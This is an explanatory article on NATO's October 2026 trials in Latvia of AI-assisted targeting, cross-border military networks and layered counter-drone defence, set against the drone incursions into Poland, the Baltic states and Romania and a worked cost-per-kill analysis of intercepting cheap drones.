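# NATO's Latvian trials of AI targeting and low-cost drone defence

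## What did NATO test in Latvia?

NATO ran two weeks of field trials at the Ādaži and Sēlija training areas in Latvia in the second half of October 2026. The trials combined three programmes. One connects the military networks of different countries, another uses artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up the decisions that come before a strike, and the third looks for ways to find and stop cheap drones. The trials ended with NATO FUSE (Federated Unified Sensing and Effects), an event that presented the three programmes together to military leaders, officials, investors and journalists.

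NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the command in Norfolk, Virginia, that develops and tests new military capabilities, led the trials. The Latvian Ministry of Defence and the National Armed Forces hosted them. As technology integrator, LMT Defence, which belongs to the Latvian mobile phone company LMT, supplied infrastructure and expertise so that equipment from many makers could work together. Nearly 100 defence companies from more than 20 countries took part alongside allied forces, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's press notice of 20 October, *Ādažos un Sēlijā norisinās līdz šim vērienīgākais NATO jauno tehnoloģiju eksperiments* (2026). The ministry said there were almost three times as many partners as in earlier years. In June, in *NATO’s DiBaX to return to Latvia for 5th anniversary* (2026), it had expected only twice as many as in 2025.

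The trials are easy to misdate to November, when most of the press coverage came out. The ministry's notice, published on a Tuesday, dated the start to that week and the end to late October. In *Destroying 9 million drones a year*, an eyewitness report for the defence magazine Warsight, Cazalet (2026) dates FUSE to 28–30 October, in the closing days of the series. Neither account places any testing in November. Two other events make this error more likely. The 2025 trials ran until 7 November, as LMT reported in *Largest NATO DiBaX to date tests AI-unmanned systems’ interoperability* (2025). On 5 November 2026, the alliance launched an online marketplace for counter-drone equipment, which NATO (2026) presented as a way to speed up buying.

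### Three programmes, one chain

Lieutenant General Marcus Annibale, ACT's deputy chief of staff for capability development, told reporters at FUSE that the three programmes form one chain to "sense, connect, understand, decide, and act".

Digital Backbone Experimentation (DiBaX) provides the "digital backbone", the secure networks, data services and interfaces through which sensors, commanders and weapons exchange information. The backbone includes 5G mobile networks and satellite links, and it can also include airships. Cazalet saw a hydrogen-powered one from the company Kelluu over one of the Ādaži ranges, where it watched the ground and relayed data for friendly forces. DiBaX is the oldest of the three programmes in Latvia and hosts the other two. It began at Ādaži in 2022, and the 2023 edition was a five-day event on communications networks. By 2025 it lasted two weeks, and ACT described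 it in *Improving Interoperability across Domains through Advanced Communications* (2025) as NATO's largest research and testing event for new defence technologies up to then. The 2026 edition added the second site at Sēlija.

Next Generation Targeting (NGT), which covers the understanding and much of the deciding, is ACT's project to speed up targeting decisions with AI and shared data. ACT wants it to cut the time between receiving information and deciding on it by more than half. Annibale said it gives commanders a shared picture across countries and systems, and options they can trust and trace back to their sources. The Latvian trials were third on NGT's 2026 calendar, after two multinational events, the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise in June and Bold Quest in September.

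The Layered Counter-UAS Initiative (LCI-X) combines sensors, command systems and weapons to defend against drones. "UAS" stands for uncrewed aircraft system, and "layered" means that a drone which gets past one kind of defence meets another. ACT's fact sheet *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative* (2026) describes the programme as a series of increasingly complex events in three-month cycles. In Romania in April, companies tried their equipment against drones that ACT flew to imitate Russian tactics. In Finland in June, the task was to link separate counter-drone cells, each a small group of equipment that can defend one place, into something larger. A third round followed in Latvia in August, and the October trials were the fourth.

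NGT and LCI-X are both "Beacon Projects", a label ACT gives each year to a few prominent initiatives that it wants to move quickly from a problem to a solution forces can adopt.

### One drone, from detection to wreckage

An invented case shows how the parts fit. Suppose that a drone crosses the Latvian border before dawn, heading for a power station 60 kilometres inside the country. It is a one-way attack drone, which flies to its target and explodes there; the best-known example is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia uses against Ukraine. It flies at 180 kilometres an hour, or three kilometres a minute, so the defenders have twenty minutes at most. (Drones do stray into Latvia. French jets on a NATO mission shot one down there in June, as AFP's *French NATO jets shoot down stray drone in Latvia* (2026) reported.)

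A sensor is any device that detects signs of the drone, such as a radar, camera, microphone or radio receiver. Two minutes after the crossing, a radar near the border detects something small, low and slow that could be a large bird or a light aircraft. A minute later and three kilometres further on, a microphone picks up a small piston engine, but neither reading alone is enough to identify the drone.

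The radar belongs to one country's forces and the microphone to another's, so connecting them means getting both readings to the same command post in a form its software can use. Otherwise, each operator has only half of the information needed to identify a drone.

In the "understand" stage, software at the command post combines the readings into one estimate of what is where, a process called sensor fusion. The estimate appears on the common operating picture, a shared display of friendly forces, threats and targets. An operator checks that no friendly aircraft is on the drone's course. Six minutes have now passed, and the drone is 18 kilometres inside the border.

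The duty officer decides whether to engage the drone, where, and with which effector, meaning anything that acts on a target, such as a missile, a gun or a jammer that blocks radio signals. She works within a command and control (C2) system, which consists of the people, procedures and software through which commanders understand a situation and give orders. The gun is too far away, and the jammer may do nothing if the drone steers without a radio link. She picks an interceptor, a drone built to destroy other drones in flight, and orders the crew to strike over forest because the target is about to pass a village.

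*Act.* The crew launches at the eighth minute. The interceptor reaches the drone at the eleventh, 33 kilometres inside the border.

Assessment follows the steps named by the five verbs, because a drone may keep flying for some distance after it is hit. At FUSE, Cazalet photographed a thermal camera's view of a target built to resemble a Shahed-136, still in a long glide after its interception. In the invented case, someone has to keep a camera on the falling drone, judge whether it could still reach the power station or a house, decide whether to send a second interceptor, and tell the police where to look for an unexploded warhead. This assessment relies on the same sensors and links as the first detection.

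These numbers are invented, but their proportions are plausible. The interceptor flew for three of the eleven minutes. The defenders spent the other eight detecting the drone, reporting it, identifying it and choosing a response, and a better interceptor would not have shortened that time. This is the argument for testing networks and decision software together with the weapons.

### Targeting begins long before a shot

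In military use, targeting means deciding what to act against and why, checking the choice against the law and the commander's aims, matching each target with a suitable means, and finding out afterwards what the action achieved. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets this out as a six-phase cycle. Most of the work comes before anyone fires, and much of it is sorting. ACT aims for NGT to reduce 10,000 potential targets to a ranked list of 1,000, but this is an ambition for the project, not a result from Latvia.

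The duty officer in the example went through a very short version of this process, while a staff planning a strike on a distant ground target goes through a long one. The October trials covered both tasks. The Latvian ministry described the NGT strand as tests for developing "deep strike", or hitting targets far behind an enemy's front line. In May, ACT wrote in *Next Generation Targeting Helps NATO Move Faster from Information to Decision* (2026) that it expected NGT and LCI-X to show defensive and offensive capability together in a partly live, partly simulated event, so a strike in the scenario did not have to involve a real missile.

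The two tasks can use the same radar and network, and the track of an incoming drone may lead back to its launch site, which then becomes a possible ground target. But the decisions are quite different. A defender has to act before the drone arrives, and the worst mistakes are to miss it, shoot at a friendly aircraft or drop the wreckage on a town. An ammunition depot 200 kilometres away will usually still be there tomorrow (a launcher on a truck may not be), so there is time to check who else is in the building. The worst mistake there is to destroy the wrong place and kill the people in it. A headline about "AI targeting" in Latvia could refer to either task, and software's success at one is not evidence that it can do the other.

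### An experiment with an audience

Reporters disagreed on what to call FUSE. The defence publisher Shephard called it an "exercise" on 3 November, in *NATO FUSE exercise plays out real-world scenario*, and a "demonstration" a day later, in *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement*. ACT's page on DiBaX uses "demonstration, test and experimentation event". The word matters because each kind of event produces different evidence. A good way to tell them apart is by how failure is treated.

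| Kind of event | Purpose | When equipment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | To learn what works, what does not and why | Engineers change it and try again; the failure is a finding |
| Exercise | To train troops and staffs for a task | The troops work around it |
| Acceptance test | To check a product against a buyer's written requirements | The buyer can refuse it |
| Sales demonstration | To persuade a possible buyer | The seller may lose the order |

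In 2026 Latvia hosted events close to each of the last three types. One was Baltic Trust, an August exercise with about 650 participants from 24 countries, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian, NATO troops collaborate on C-UAS battlefield tactics in Exercise Baltic Trust*. According to NCIA (2026), the agency that runs NATO's communications, companies' systems in an earlier technical test only had to connect securely and exchange information through common standards, while at Baltic Trust the best of them had to be useful to troops and to commanders making decisions. The exercise also included the third round of an experiment, LCI-X, so these types of event can overlap.

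NATO's test range at Sēlija held its first campaign of "testing, evaluation, verification and validation" from 9 to 13 March. In engineering, verification means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job its users need. This campaign was closer to an acceptance test, although a true one would also involve a buyer and a contract. According to Unmanned Airspace (2026), which drew on a NATO press release, interceptors can fly fast and high at the site, and electronic warfare can be tested in the open. In *Ādažu poligonā notiks pretdronu aizsardzības sistēmu C-UAS demonstrācija*, the ministry announced what was clearly a sales demonstration, planned for 27 August at Ādaži. One Spanish company, GDELS-Santa Bárbara Sistemas, was to show its counter-drone equipment on an infantry fighting vehicle to help the Latvian forces choose what to fit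 to their own.

The October trials were an experiment for most of their two weeks. Companies had time on the range to test their products, improve them and try them with those of other makers. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads ACT, told reporters that the point was to have companies work with NATO "to see what are the problems to solve". ACT hopes DiBaX will lead to product improvements, proposals for making systems work together and requirements for later purchases, as well as some solutions that are ready for use.

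FUSE also included an exercise-style scenario. According to Shephard, the scenario involved a drone swarm and an uncrewed ground vehicle evacuating a casualty, and was used to show how equipment might fit into the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI), NATO's plan to link sensors, command systems and weapons along its eastern border.

The event also had much in common with a demonstration, although Vandier said, "It's not a show." In the same briefing, he pointed out that start-ups now had venture capitalists in the room and no longer needed to look for money afterwards. On the registration page, NATO (2026) invited chiefs of defence and the officials in charge of each country's arms purchases to a programme for distinguished visitors on 29 and 30 October, meant to provide "operational evidence" for decisions on what to adopt. A parallel programme was for procurement authorities, industry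 and investors.

These two purposes conflict. An experiment is most useful when it exposes failures, which the people preparing a defence chief's visit want to avoid. By the last days of a two-week trial, engineers have also had time to adjust their systems to the range, weather and targets. An interception in front of visitors therefore shows that the equipment can intercept a target under those conditions, but it does not establish a success rate. That would require the number of attempts, the conditions of each and the number of misses.

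Of the four kinds of event, FUSE was the least like an acceptance test. Neither NATO's invitation nor the ministry's notice mentions a requirement that products had to meet or an order that depended on the results. A government interested in a product it saw at Ādaži would still have to write its own requirements and test the product against them.

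## What did the airspace incursions reveal?

Between September 2025 and October 2026, drones from the war in Ukraine repeatedly entered the airspace of NATO's eastern members. *Latvia sends mobile intercept units to Russian border* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that by late May 2026, independent Russian journalists had counted at least 24 drone incidents in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania since early 2025. Some of the drones were Russian and some Ukrainian, and most had probably strayed on the way to a target outside NATO. Drones from both sides exposed the same weaknesses. Defenders detected low-flying drones late and were slow to identify them. They also had little besides fighter jets to send against the drones, and had to follow peacetime rules.

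### Poland, September 2025

The largest incursion began at about 11.30 p.m. on 9 September 2025 and lasted about seven hours. Russian drones crossed into Poland, most of them from Belarus. According to the drone news site DroneXL (2026), a Polish presidential adviser put the number of drones at 21, while Poland reported 19 violations to the UN Security Council. Some later estimates exceed 30.

Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down at least three drones, or four by the Polish prime minister's count. This was the first time a NATO member had fired on Russian equipment since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Dutch jets had operated from Poland since 1 September and that NATO supported them with a tanker and an Italian radar plane based in Estonia.

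On the lower counts, the jets shot down between one in seven and one in five of the drones. Their hit rate can't be worked out from this, because it leaves out how many drones the pilots let pass and how many shots missed. In at least one miss, a Polish F-16 fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile meant for aircraft, at a Gerbera, a light Russian drone often used as a decoy. The missile went astray and destroyed the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola. This was the worst damage of the night, as the drones were unarmed.

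Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can do when it feels threatened. On 12 September, NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation to reinforce the whole eastern border with allied aircraft, ships and air defences. Defense One (2025) reported that Britain, Denmark, France and Germany had already sent forces, and that in the operation's first action, a Rafale jet and a Polish helicopter responded to a drone over Romania.

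Also that autumn, three Russian MiG-31 fighters flew near the Estonian island of Vaindloo for about 12 minutes without flight plans or transponders, which identify aircraft to controllers. Estonia then made the second Article 4 request in two weeks. In Scandinavia, civilian airports closed after reports of drones, and Denmark banned civilian drone flights around an EU summit. According to DroneXL, the authorities later acknowledged that several of the best-known "drones" had been ordinary aircraft.

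### The Baltic states and Romania, 2026

In spring 2026, many of the stray drones were Ukrainian. Ukraine was attacking Ust-Luga and Primorsk, two Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea, and some of its drones ended up in NATO countries. The first known case of the series was in Lithuania on 23 March, and drones crashed in Latvia and Estonia two days later.

On 7 May, three drones entered Latvia from the direction of Russia. One left and two crashed, one of them into an empty fuel depot at Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres from the border. The crash damaged the depot's storage tanks, according to InternetUA's *Винищувач НАТО збив безпілотник над Латвією* (2026). The Latvian government collapsed that month in the wake of the incident. A NATO jet also shot down a stray Ukrainian drone over Estonia in May, and the French jets mentioned earlier did the same over Latvia in June.

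The most harmful drone incursion was in Romania, where a Geran-2, the Russian-built version of the Shahed-136, hit an apartment block in the city of Galați on 29 May after about four minutes in Romanian airspace. A woman suffered burns, and doctors treated her 14-year-old son for a suspected acute stress reaction. These were the first injuries caused by a drone incursion on allied territory. DroneXL described them as the first from any incursion, but a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile killed two people on a farm at Przewodów in Poland in 2022.

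Another drone entered Latvia over the Balvi district on 14 August, during a large drone attack on Russia's Leningrad region. The Latvian military issued an alert for four border districts after 4 a.m., and news came about half an hour later that a NATO fighter had destroyed the drone. A military spokeswoman said the jet had hit it at considerable altitude, so fragments could have scattered over a wide area.

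Lithuania had two incidents within three days in September. Early on Sunday 13 September, an unidentified object crossed the country in about 20 minutes and flew on into Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave on the Baltic. Juozapaitis reported in *NKVC vadovas* that the head of Lithuania's National Crisis Management Centre said the object had most likely been a drone.

Shortly after midnight on 15 September, NATO jets shot down a drone near the village of Pratkūnai, about 100 kilometres from Vilnius. It was the first drone destroyed over Lithuania. It had probably entered from Belarus. It spent about 30 minutes in Lithuanian airspace and flew along the edges of populated areas, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace* (2026). The authorities had time to warn people in the Vilnius region before the interception. The Italian jets came from Šiauliai airbase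 in northern Lithuania, according to NATO's *Secretary General and Lithuanian Prime Minister discuss eastern flank defence* (2026). The drone carried an explosive device, which specialists made safe on the ground.

On 18 October, two days before the Latvian defence ministry announced the start of the trials, a drone exploded in the Pasvalys district of northern Lithuania. Prime Minister Mindaugas Sinkevičius said the next day that it was Ukrainian, had carried explosives and had entered from Poland, according to nra.lv's *Lietuva plašāk komentē svētdienas drona incidentu* (2026). Pasvalys is roughly 200 kilometres from the Polish border, so a straight flight at the speed of the drone in the invented example would take more than an hour.

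### Whose drones were they?

Wreckage usually shows who built a drone, but finding out why the drone crossed a border is harder, because long-range drones navigate largely by satellite and both sides interfere with the signals. Jammers drown out the signals, so the drone has to estimate its position from its last known one, and the error grows as it flies. Spoofers transmit false signals, so the drone miscalculates its position and changes course to compensate. Unlike jammers, spoofers can in principle steer a drone towards a chosen country.

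| Incident | Whose drone | Why it crossed the border |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 9–10 September 2025 | Russian | Disputed: deliberate according to Poland, which Russia denies |
| Latvia, 7 May 2026 | Ukrainian | Russian jamming, according to a Latvian officer |
| Romania, 29 May 2026 | Russian | Probably strayed during an attack on Ukraine |
| Latvia, 14 August 2026 | Probably Ukrainian | Russian electronic warfare, according to Latvia |
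| Lithuania, 13 September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lithuania, 15 September 2026 | Russian | Probably Ukrainian electronic warfare, according to Lithuania's president |
| Lithuania, 18 October 2026 | Ukrainian | Not established |

The most serious dispute over intent concerns the drones that entered Poland. Polish officials said Russia had sent them on purpose. Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no strikes on Polish targets, and Belarus said jamming had thrown drones off course. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, called the incursion reckless but said NATO was still looking into whether it had been a mistake. The best evidence for a deliberate act is the number of drones, since 19 or more in one night are hard to explain by separate faults. But the same jamming can send a whole group off course. The lack of explosives is also inconclusive, because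 unarmed drones would suit either a test of Polish defences or a raid meant to distract Ukrainian ones.

The MiG-31 flight is a stronger case for a deliberate violation than the Galați drone, because trained crews flew the jets for all 12 minutes. Russia denied that the jets had left international airspace. The drone was one of 232 that Russia launched at Ukraine that night, and no comparable evidence suggests that Russia aimed it at Romania, so a stray is the simpler explanation. Romania still held Russia responsible, expelled the Russian consul in Constanța and closed the consulate.

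The dispute over the Ukrainian drones is about what Russia intended. Major Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian military's centre for autonomous systems, told reporters that Russia was using "very powerful" jamming to disrupt their navigation. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, went further, saying that Russia might be deliberately diverting the drones towards the Baltic states for propaganda. But Russia has an obvious defensive reason to jam drones near its oil ports, and they would go astray whether or not it wanted them in Latvia. Recordings of false satellite signals that consistently pushed drones westward would be much better evidence for Sybiha's claim than the crashes are.

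The press can also state attributions more firmly than the evidence supports. On 14 August, the Latvian defence ministry said only that a "foreign" drone had entered Latvian airspace because of "Russian electromagnetic warfare", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO jets shoot down drone in Latvian airspace*. NATO opened an investigation, according to CNA's *NATO jets shoot down drone in Latvian airspace* (2026). Some news outlets inferred from the ministry's wording that the drone was Ukrainian. A month later, a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *NATO fighter shoots down drone in Lithuania* (2026) listed it among the stray Ukrainian drones without noting that this was an inference, though a reasonable one given the attack under way that night.

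The drone shot down over Lithuania on 15 September was at first misidentified. A Ukrainian military source told Reuters that photographs of the wreckage appeared to show a Geran-2 (Lrytas, *Ukrainos šaltinis*, 2026). The next day, President Gitanas Nausėda said that it was a Gerbera. He thought it had been on its way to Ukraine when it was "diverted from its course by Ukrainian electronic warfare measures" (The Moscow Times, *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine*, 2026). He added that it was most likely not a deliberate act against Lithuania (Jakučionis, *Gitanas Nausėda*, 2026). Other Lithuanian politicians doubted this and asked whether it had been a provocation (Jačauskas, *Politikai kelia klausimų, ar „Gerbera“ tikrai nebuvo rusų provokacija*). Nausėda's account rested on preliminary information, but Lithuania had little reason to play down a Russian attack.

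These differences matter more to diplomats than to the crew of an air-defence post. A stray Ukrainian drone can carry as much explosive as a Russian one, and the crew has to decide what to do long before anyone examines the wreckage.

### Gaps that equipment could narrow

The incident at Rēzekne is the clearest sign of poor coverage at low altitude. Hills, trees and the curve of the earth hide a low-flying drone from a distant radar. Ruitenberg called low-altitude defence one of the most critical security gaps in the three Baltic countries. A drone flying at three kilometres a minute would take about 13 minutes to get from the border to the depot. By contrast, the drone of 14 August flew high, and a fighter destroyed it. The comparison is only suggestive, because Latvia has not published radar records from either day.

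More sensors and earlier warning from other countries could help with this. Nausėda said after the September incident that Lithuania should detect such drones "preferably while they are still over neighboring countries", as Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026) quoted him. For drones that come through Poland or Latvia, this requires allies to share data. Lithuania cannot rely on Belarus or Russia to share theirs, so it needs sensors that can detect drones across the border. Because Vilnius is close to Belarus, even good sensors would give the city only a few more minutes of warning.

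Late identification was a separate problem. On 13 September, Lithuanian officials knew that something was crossing the country's territory, but it had left by the time they could say it was probably a drone. The Danish authorities had the opposite problem because people mistook ordinary aircraft for drones. Combining several kinds of sensor should reduce both errors. Phone warnings from Ukraine may also help. If Ukraine loses contact with a drone near the border, it can alert its neighbours before a camera can identify the model. Ukraine would have to make a political decision about how much of its flight plans to share.

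There were also few suitable weapons near the border. Fighter jets made every interception described above, although a jet and its missile cost far more than the drone. Jets also have to be close enough to reach the drone in time. The drone at Galați was over Romania for four minutes, half the time the defenders in the invented example needed to launch an interceptor.

Latvia decided to respond by putting interceptors close to the border. In late May, Kairišs announced teams of up to four soldiers in four-wheel-drive vehicles, equipped with interceptor drones from the Latvian makers Origin Robotics and Eraser. He wanted them operational by early June. Ukraine has used mobile teams against Russian drones since 2022, at first mostly with guns and increasingly with interceptor drones. Latvia was also considering the A-29 Super Tucano, a propeller-driven attack aircraft slow enough to chase drones,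 and its government had set aside more than €1 billion for air defence, according to InternetUA. In July, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, announced that the alliance would spend more than $40 billion on counter-drone equipment over five years, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO announces new arms deals* (2026).

### Gaps in staffing, law and politics

Kairišs told Ruitenberg that his teams were an "initial capability" that would meet the demands of the public and politicians, but said, "We need a lot of teams to fully cover the border." Latvia keeps the number of teams secret. Its border with Russia and Belarus is nearly 400 kilometres long, so if one team could guard 10 kilometres, Latvia would need 40 teams on duty at any moment. Three shifts a day would require 120 teams and up to 480 soldiers, plus more to cover leave, illness and training, in a country of about 1.9 million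 people.

Better, longer-range interceptors would reduce this number, and automation could reduce it further. Kairišs hopes eventually to keep interceptor drones in canisters along the border, where a command centre could launch them without a crew on site. He said Latvia was already testing such canisters. People would still have to maintain them, watch the screens at night and give the order to launch.

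Authority to give that order was a problem between countries as much as within them. Allies that put forces under NATO command often attach national caveats, which restrict where and how commanders can use those forces. In October 2025, the Lithuanian defence minister said that her country no longer required political approval to shoot down Russian aircraft. But The Moscow Times (2025) pointed out that the fighters then patrolling Lithuanian skies belonged to Hungary and Spain. Lithuania could change the rules for its own ground-based air defences but could not remove restrictions that other governments had placed on their pilots.

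Those pilots were flying Baltic Air Policing, a mission that had existed since 2004. Air policing is a peacetime task in which jets take off to identify an aircraft that has no flight plan or does not answer the radio, and escort it if necessary. Air defence deals with objects that may be hostile and may have to be destroyed before they reach a target. Defence Matters notes that rules for air defence must allow decisions within minutes, often on incomplete information.

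At the Ankara summit in July 2026, allies agreed to turn Baltic Air Policing into an air defence mission. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe now holds the authority to fire and delegates it through the air operations centre at Uedem in Germany to the pilot, according to Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button". It is hard to tell how much time this saves. NATO jets had already shot down drones over Estonia in May and Latvia in June under the old mission, so the earlier rules did not forbid this. The two interceptions after the summit, in August and September, each came after about half an hour of alert or flight, but those totals do not show how long anyone waited for permission.

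NATO had also been rewriting its standing plan for air and missile defence. Grynkewich told the US Senate in March that this was the first rewrite in decades and should be finished by the summer (DefenseScoop, 2026). By mid-September, NATO was putting the plan into effect (Altman, 2026, *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense*). The rewrite is meant to align national plans with NATO's and draws on LCI-X, the drone-defence programme in the Latvian trials, according to *Sense, Make Sense, Act*, an article from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power. The trials can therefore affect the rules for air defence as well as the choice of equipment.

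Until the new plan is in place, Eastern Sentry handles much of the coordination. Grynkewich told the senators that it "stitches together a number of disparate air and missile defense capabilities", and it relies largely on forces that members already have. On 23 July, Danish and Dutch F-35s, French jets, British carrier aircraft and a NATO surveillance drone practised finding, tracking and engaging targets with land and naval forces, Allison reported. NATO's military leaders said in May that the alliance was "seeing results" from this and similar operations in the Arctic and the Baltic, according to NATO (2026). Their statement gave no figures for drones detected or stopped. Eastern Sentry had not closed the gap at Galați, which the drone hit more than eight months after the operation began.

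The handover between military and civilian authorities is the weakness with the least public evidence. During an incursion, soldiers track the drone, while civilian officials warn residents, close airports and send police to the wreckage. On 14 August and 15 September, people received alerts before the jets fired, so the warnings worked at least to that extent. The airport closures in Scandinavia illustrate the problem better, because civilian authorities had to act on unconfirmed sightings. Shared displays could shorten such handovers, but governments must first decide who may close an airport and on what evidence.

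Even with a clear picture and a willing pilot, someone has to judge whether it is safe to fire. Grynkewich said in 2025 that shooting at a drone is an easier decision than shooting at a crewed aircraft, but that commanders must still consider "where is it, what's underneath it when we shoot it down", and what the drone threatens. The Lithuanian drone of 15 September flew past the edges of populated areas for part of its half hour, and a shot at the wrong moment could have dropped an armed drone on a house. Smaller weapons and better predictions of where debris will fall can reduce this risk but not remove it. A missile wrecked a home at Wyryki-Wola while chasing a drone that carried no explosives, and a drone that got through at Galați injured people in their home. A commander has a few minutes to decide which of these outcomes is more likely, and the law and the government must set beforehand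 how much risk to the people below is acceptable.

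## Why does stopping a cheap drone cost so much?

The missile that wrecked the house at Wyryki-Wola probably cost 60 to 100 times as much as the decoy it missed. Engineers designed such missiles to catch fast aircraft that cost tens of millions of dollars, so each one carries a rocket motor and a radar seeker that are more than it needs to stop a slow drone with a piston engine. The defender therefore spends far more on each shot than the attacker spends on each drone, which military planners call a cost-exchange problem. A long attack can drain the defender's budget or missile stocks even if no drone gets through.

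### What the published prices cover

A Shahed-type drone costs an estimated $15,000 to $60,000. The high figure comes from a Wall Street Journal estimate of Russia's production costs, cited by UNITED24 Media. *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* (Ruitenberg, 2026) cites the low figure from a May 2026 report by Ali Javaheri, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook. Javaheri estimated that the missiles fired at such drones in the Middle East cost $1 million to $12 million each.

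The Kyiv Independent reports a price of about $10,000 for a lighter Russian drone from a factory in Tatarstan, a description that fits the Gerbera. It also lists prices for three ground-launched missiles, including the AIM-120 fired by NASAMS. The Polish F-16 used the same type of missile, so that price is a fair guide to the cost of a shot from a jet. DroneXL (2025) reported a price of a few thousand dollars for Ukrainian interceptor drones.

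| Item | Price | What the price covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-type drone | $15,000–50,000 | One drone | Ruitenberg, May 2026 |
| Shahed-type drone | $35,000–60,000 | Making one drone | UNITED24 Media |
| Light drone, probably a Gerbera | About $10,000 | One drone | Kyiv Independent |
| IRIS-T missile | About $450,000 | Missile only | Kyiv Independent |
| NASAMS missile | $600,000–1 million | Missile only | Kyiv Independent |
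| Patriot missile | Nearly $4 million | Missile only | Kyiv Independent |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,500–6,000 | Drone only | DroneXL, October 2025 |

The prices for the defender's weapons exclude the launcher, radar and crew. Using jets also adds the cost of flying time. At an assumed $30,000 an hour for each aircraft, two jets in the air for two hours add $120,000, whether or not they fire. Gun ammunition is cheap compared with a missile, but guns reach only a few kilometres, so most of the money goes on buying and crewing enough of them.

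Contract prices can overstate what a drone costs. Taiwan paid over $1 million apiece for 291 long-range Altius drones from the American maker Anduril, but according to UNITED24 Media the price also covered training and support. Comparing that price with the cost of making a Shahed alone would exaggerate the difference in cost between the two drones.

Politicians sometimes exaggerate the gap as well. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Taking notes from Ukraine*, said it was "not sustainable" to shoot down drones costing one or two thousand dollars with missiles costing half a million or a million. On those numbers, a missile costs 250 to 1,000 times as much as its target. But one or two thousand dollars is the price of a small battlefield drone. Against a $35,000 Shahed, the exchange is still bad, but the same missiles cost 14 to 29 times as much as the drone.

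### From the price of a shot to the price of a kill

Some shots miss, so a kill costs more than a shot. Suppose that each shot costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, that the shots are independent of each other, and that the defender keeps firing until one succeeds. Call the expected total cost *E*. The defender pays *c* for the first shot whatever happens. With probability 1 − *p* it misses, and the defender is back at the start, with the same expected cost still to come. Therefore:

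*E* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = *c*/*p*.

A hypothetical $1 million missile that hits nine times out of ten costs an average of about $1.11 million per kill ($1 million / 0.9). A hypothetical $5,000 interceptor drone that hits half the time costs an average of $10,000 per kill. Shooting down a $35,000 drone therefore costs about 32 times the drone's price with missiles, but less than a third of its price with interceptors.

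The interceptor's poor hit rate hardly matters in this comparison, because its cost per kill would stay below the price of the drone unless its success rate fell under one in seven. A missile with a 90% success rate would have to cost no more than $31,500 to break even, which is close to the $30,000 per engagement that Javaheri recommended investors look for.

The formula's main weakness is that it assumes each shot succeeds or fails independently. Fog that hides a drone from one interceptor's camera will hide it from the next one too, and a software fault can affect a whole batch of interceptors. In such conditions the second shot is likely to fail for the same reason as the first, so using an average success rate measured in good weather makes the estimated cost too low. The formula also assumes the defender has unlimited time, but a drone heading for a power station must be stopped before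 it arrives.

### When an expensive shot is worth it

The defender stands to lose the drone's target, which can be valuable enough to justify a very expensive shot, so the drone's price is often the wrong comparison.

Suppose that a drone will do damage worth *V* if it gets through, and that there is time for only one shot. A missile costs $1 million and leaves a 10% chance of damage, for an expected total cost of $1 million + 0.1*V*. An interceptor costs $5,000 and leaves a 50% chance, for a total of $5,000 + 0.5*V*. The totals are equal when *V* is about $2.5 million, regardless of the drone's $35,000 price. If *V* is higher, as it is when the drone is heading for a large transformer or an apartment block, the missile is the better choice.

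Extra time favours the cheaper interceptor. In the invented example, the defenders reached the drone with nine minutes to spare, perhaps enough for two more attempts. Three independent attempts with the interceptor leave a 12.5% chance of damage and cost $8,750 on average, because the crew often doesn't need the second or third. The missile is then worth its price only if the target is worth more than about $40 million. Usually it makes sense to try the interceptor first and keep the missile in reserve, which is one argument for layered defence.

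But *c*/*p* leaves out some of the cheap weapon's costs, because the defender pays for sensors and crews even when no drones come. Latvia has put acoustic sensors along its whole eastern border, and the Latvian Ministry of Defence (2025) planned to spend €50 million on drone capabilities in 2026, up from €20 million in 2025. Crews also need training, and NATO members aim to train five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027.

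If these fixed costs come to *F* a year and the defenders shoot down *N* drones, each kill costs *c*/*p* + *F*/*N*. Short range makes *F* large, because an interceptor with a reach of 10 kilometres can't protect a town 50 kilometres away. Suppose that each of the 120 teams estimated earlier for Latvia's eastern border costs $250,000 a year, including pay, a vehicle and a share of the sensors, for a total of $30 million. This adds $3,000 to the cost of each kill if the teams shoot down 10,000 drones a year, but $3 million if they shoot down ten, which makes the cheap interceptor more expensive per kill than the missile.

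Jets have much higher fixed costs, but allies keep them for other tasks and would pay most of those costs anyway. For a few stray drones a year, a missile from a jet already on patrol may therefore be cheaper. An EU paper quoted by European Security & Defence (2026) calls the use of jets and air-to-air missiles against drones "operationally possible, but fiscally unsustainable". That is true of a mass attack, but less so of the incidents so far. At $1.11 million per kill, shooting down a drone in each of the 24 Baltic incidents counted by late May 2026 would have cost about $27 million in missiles. Latvia alone planned to spend €200.54 million strengthening its air defence that year. In peacetime, saving time is a better argument for interceptors near the border than saving money.

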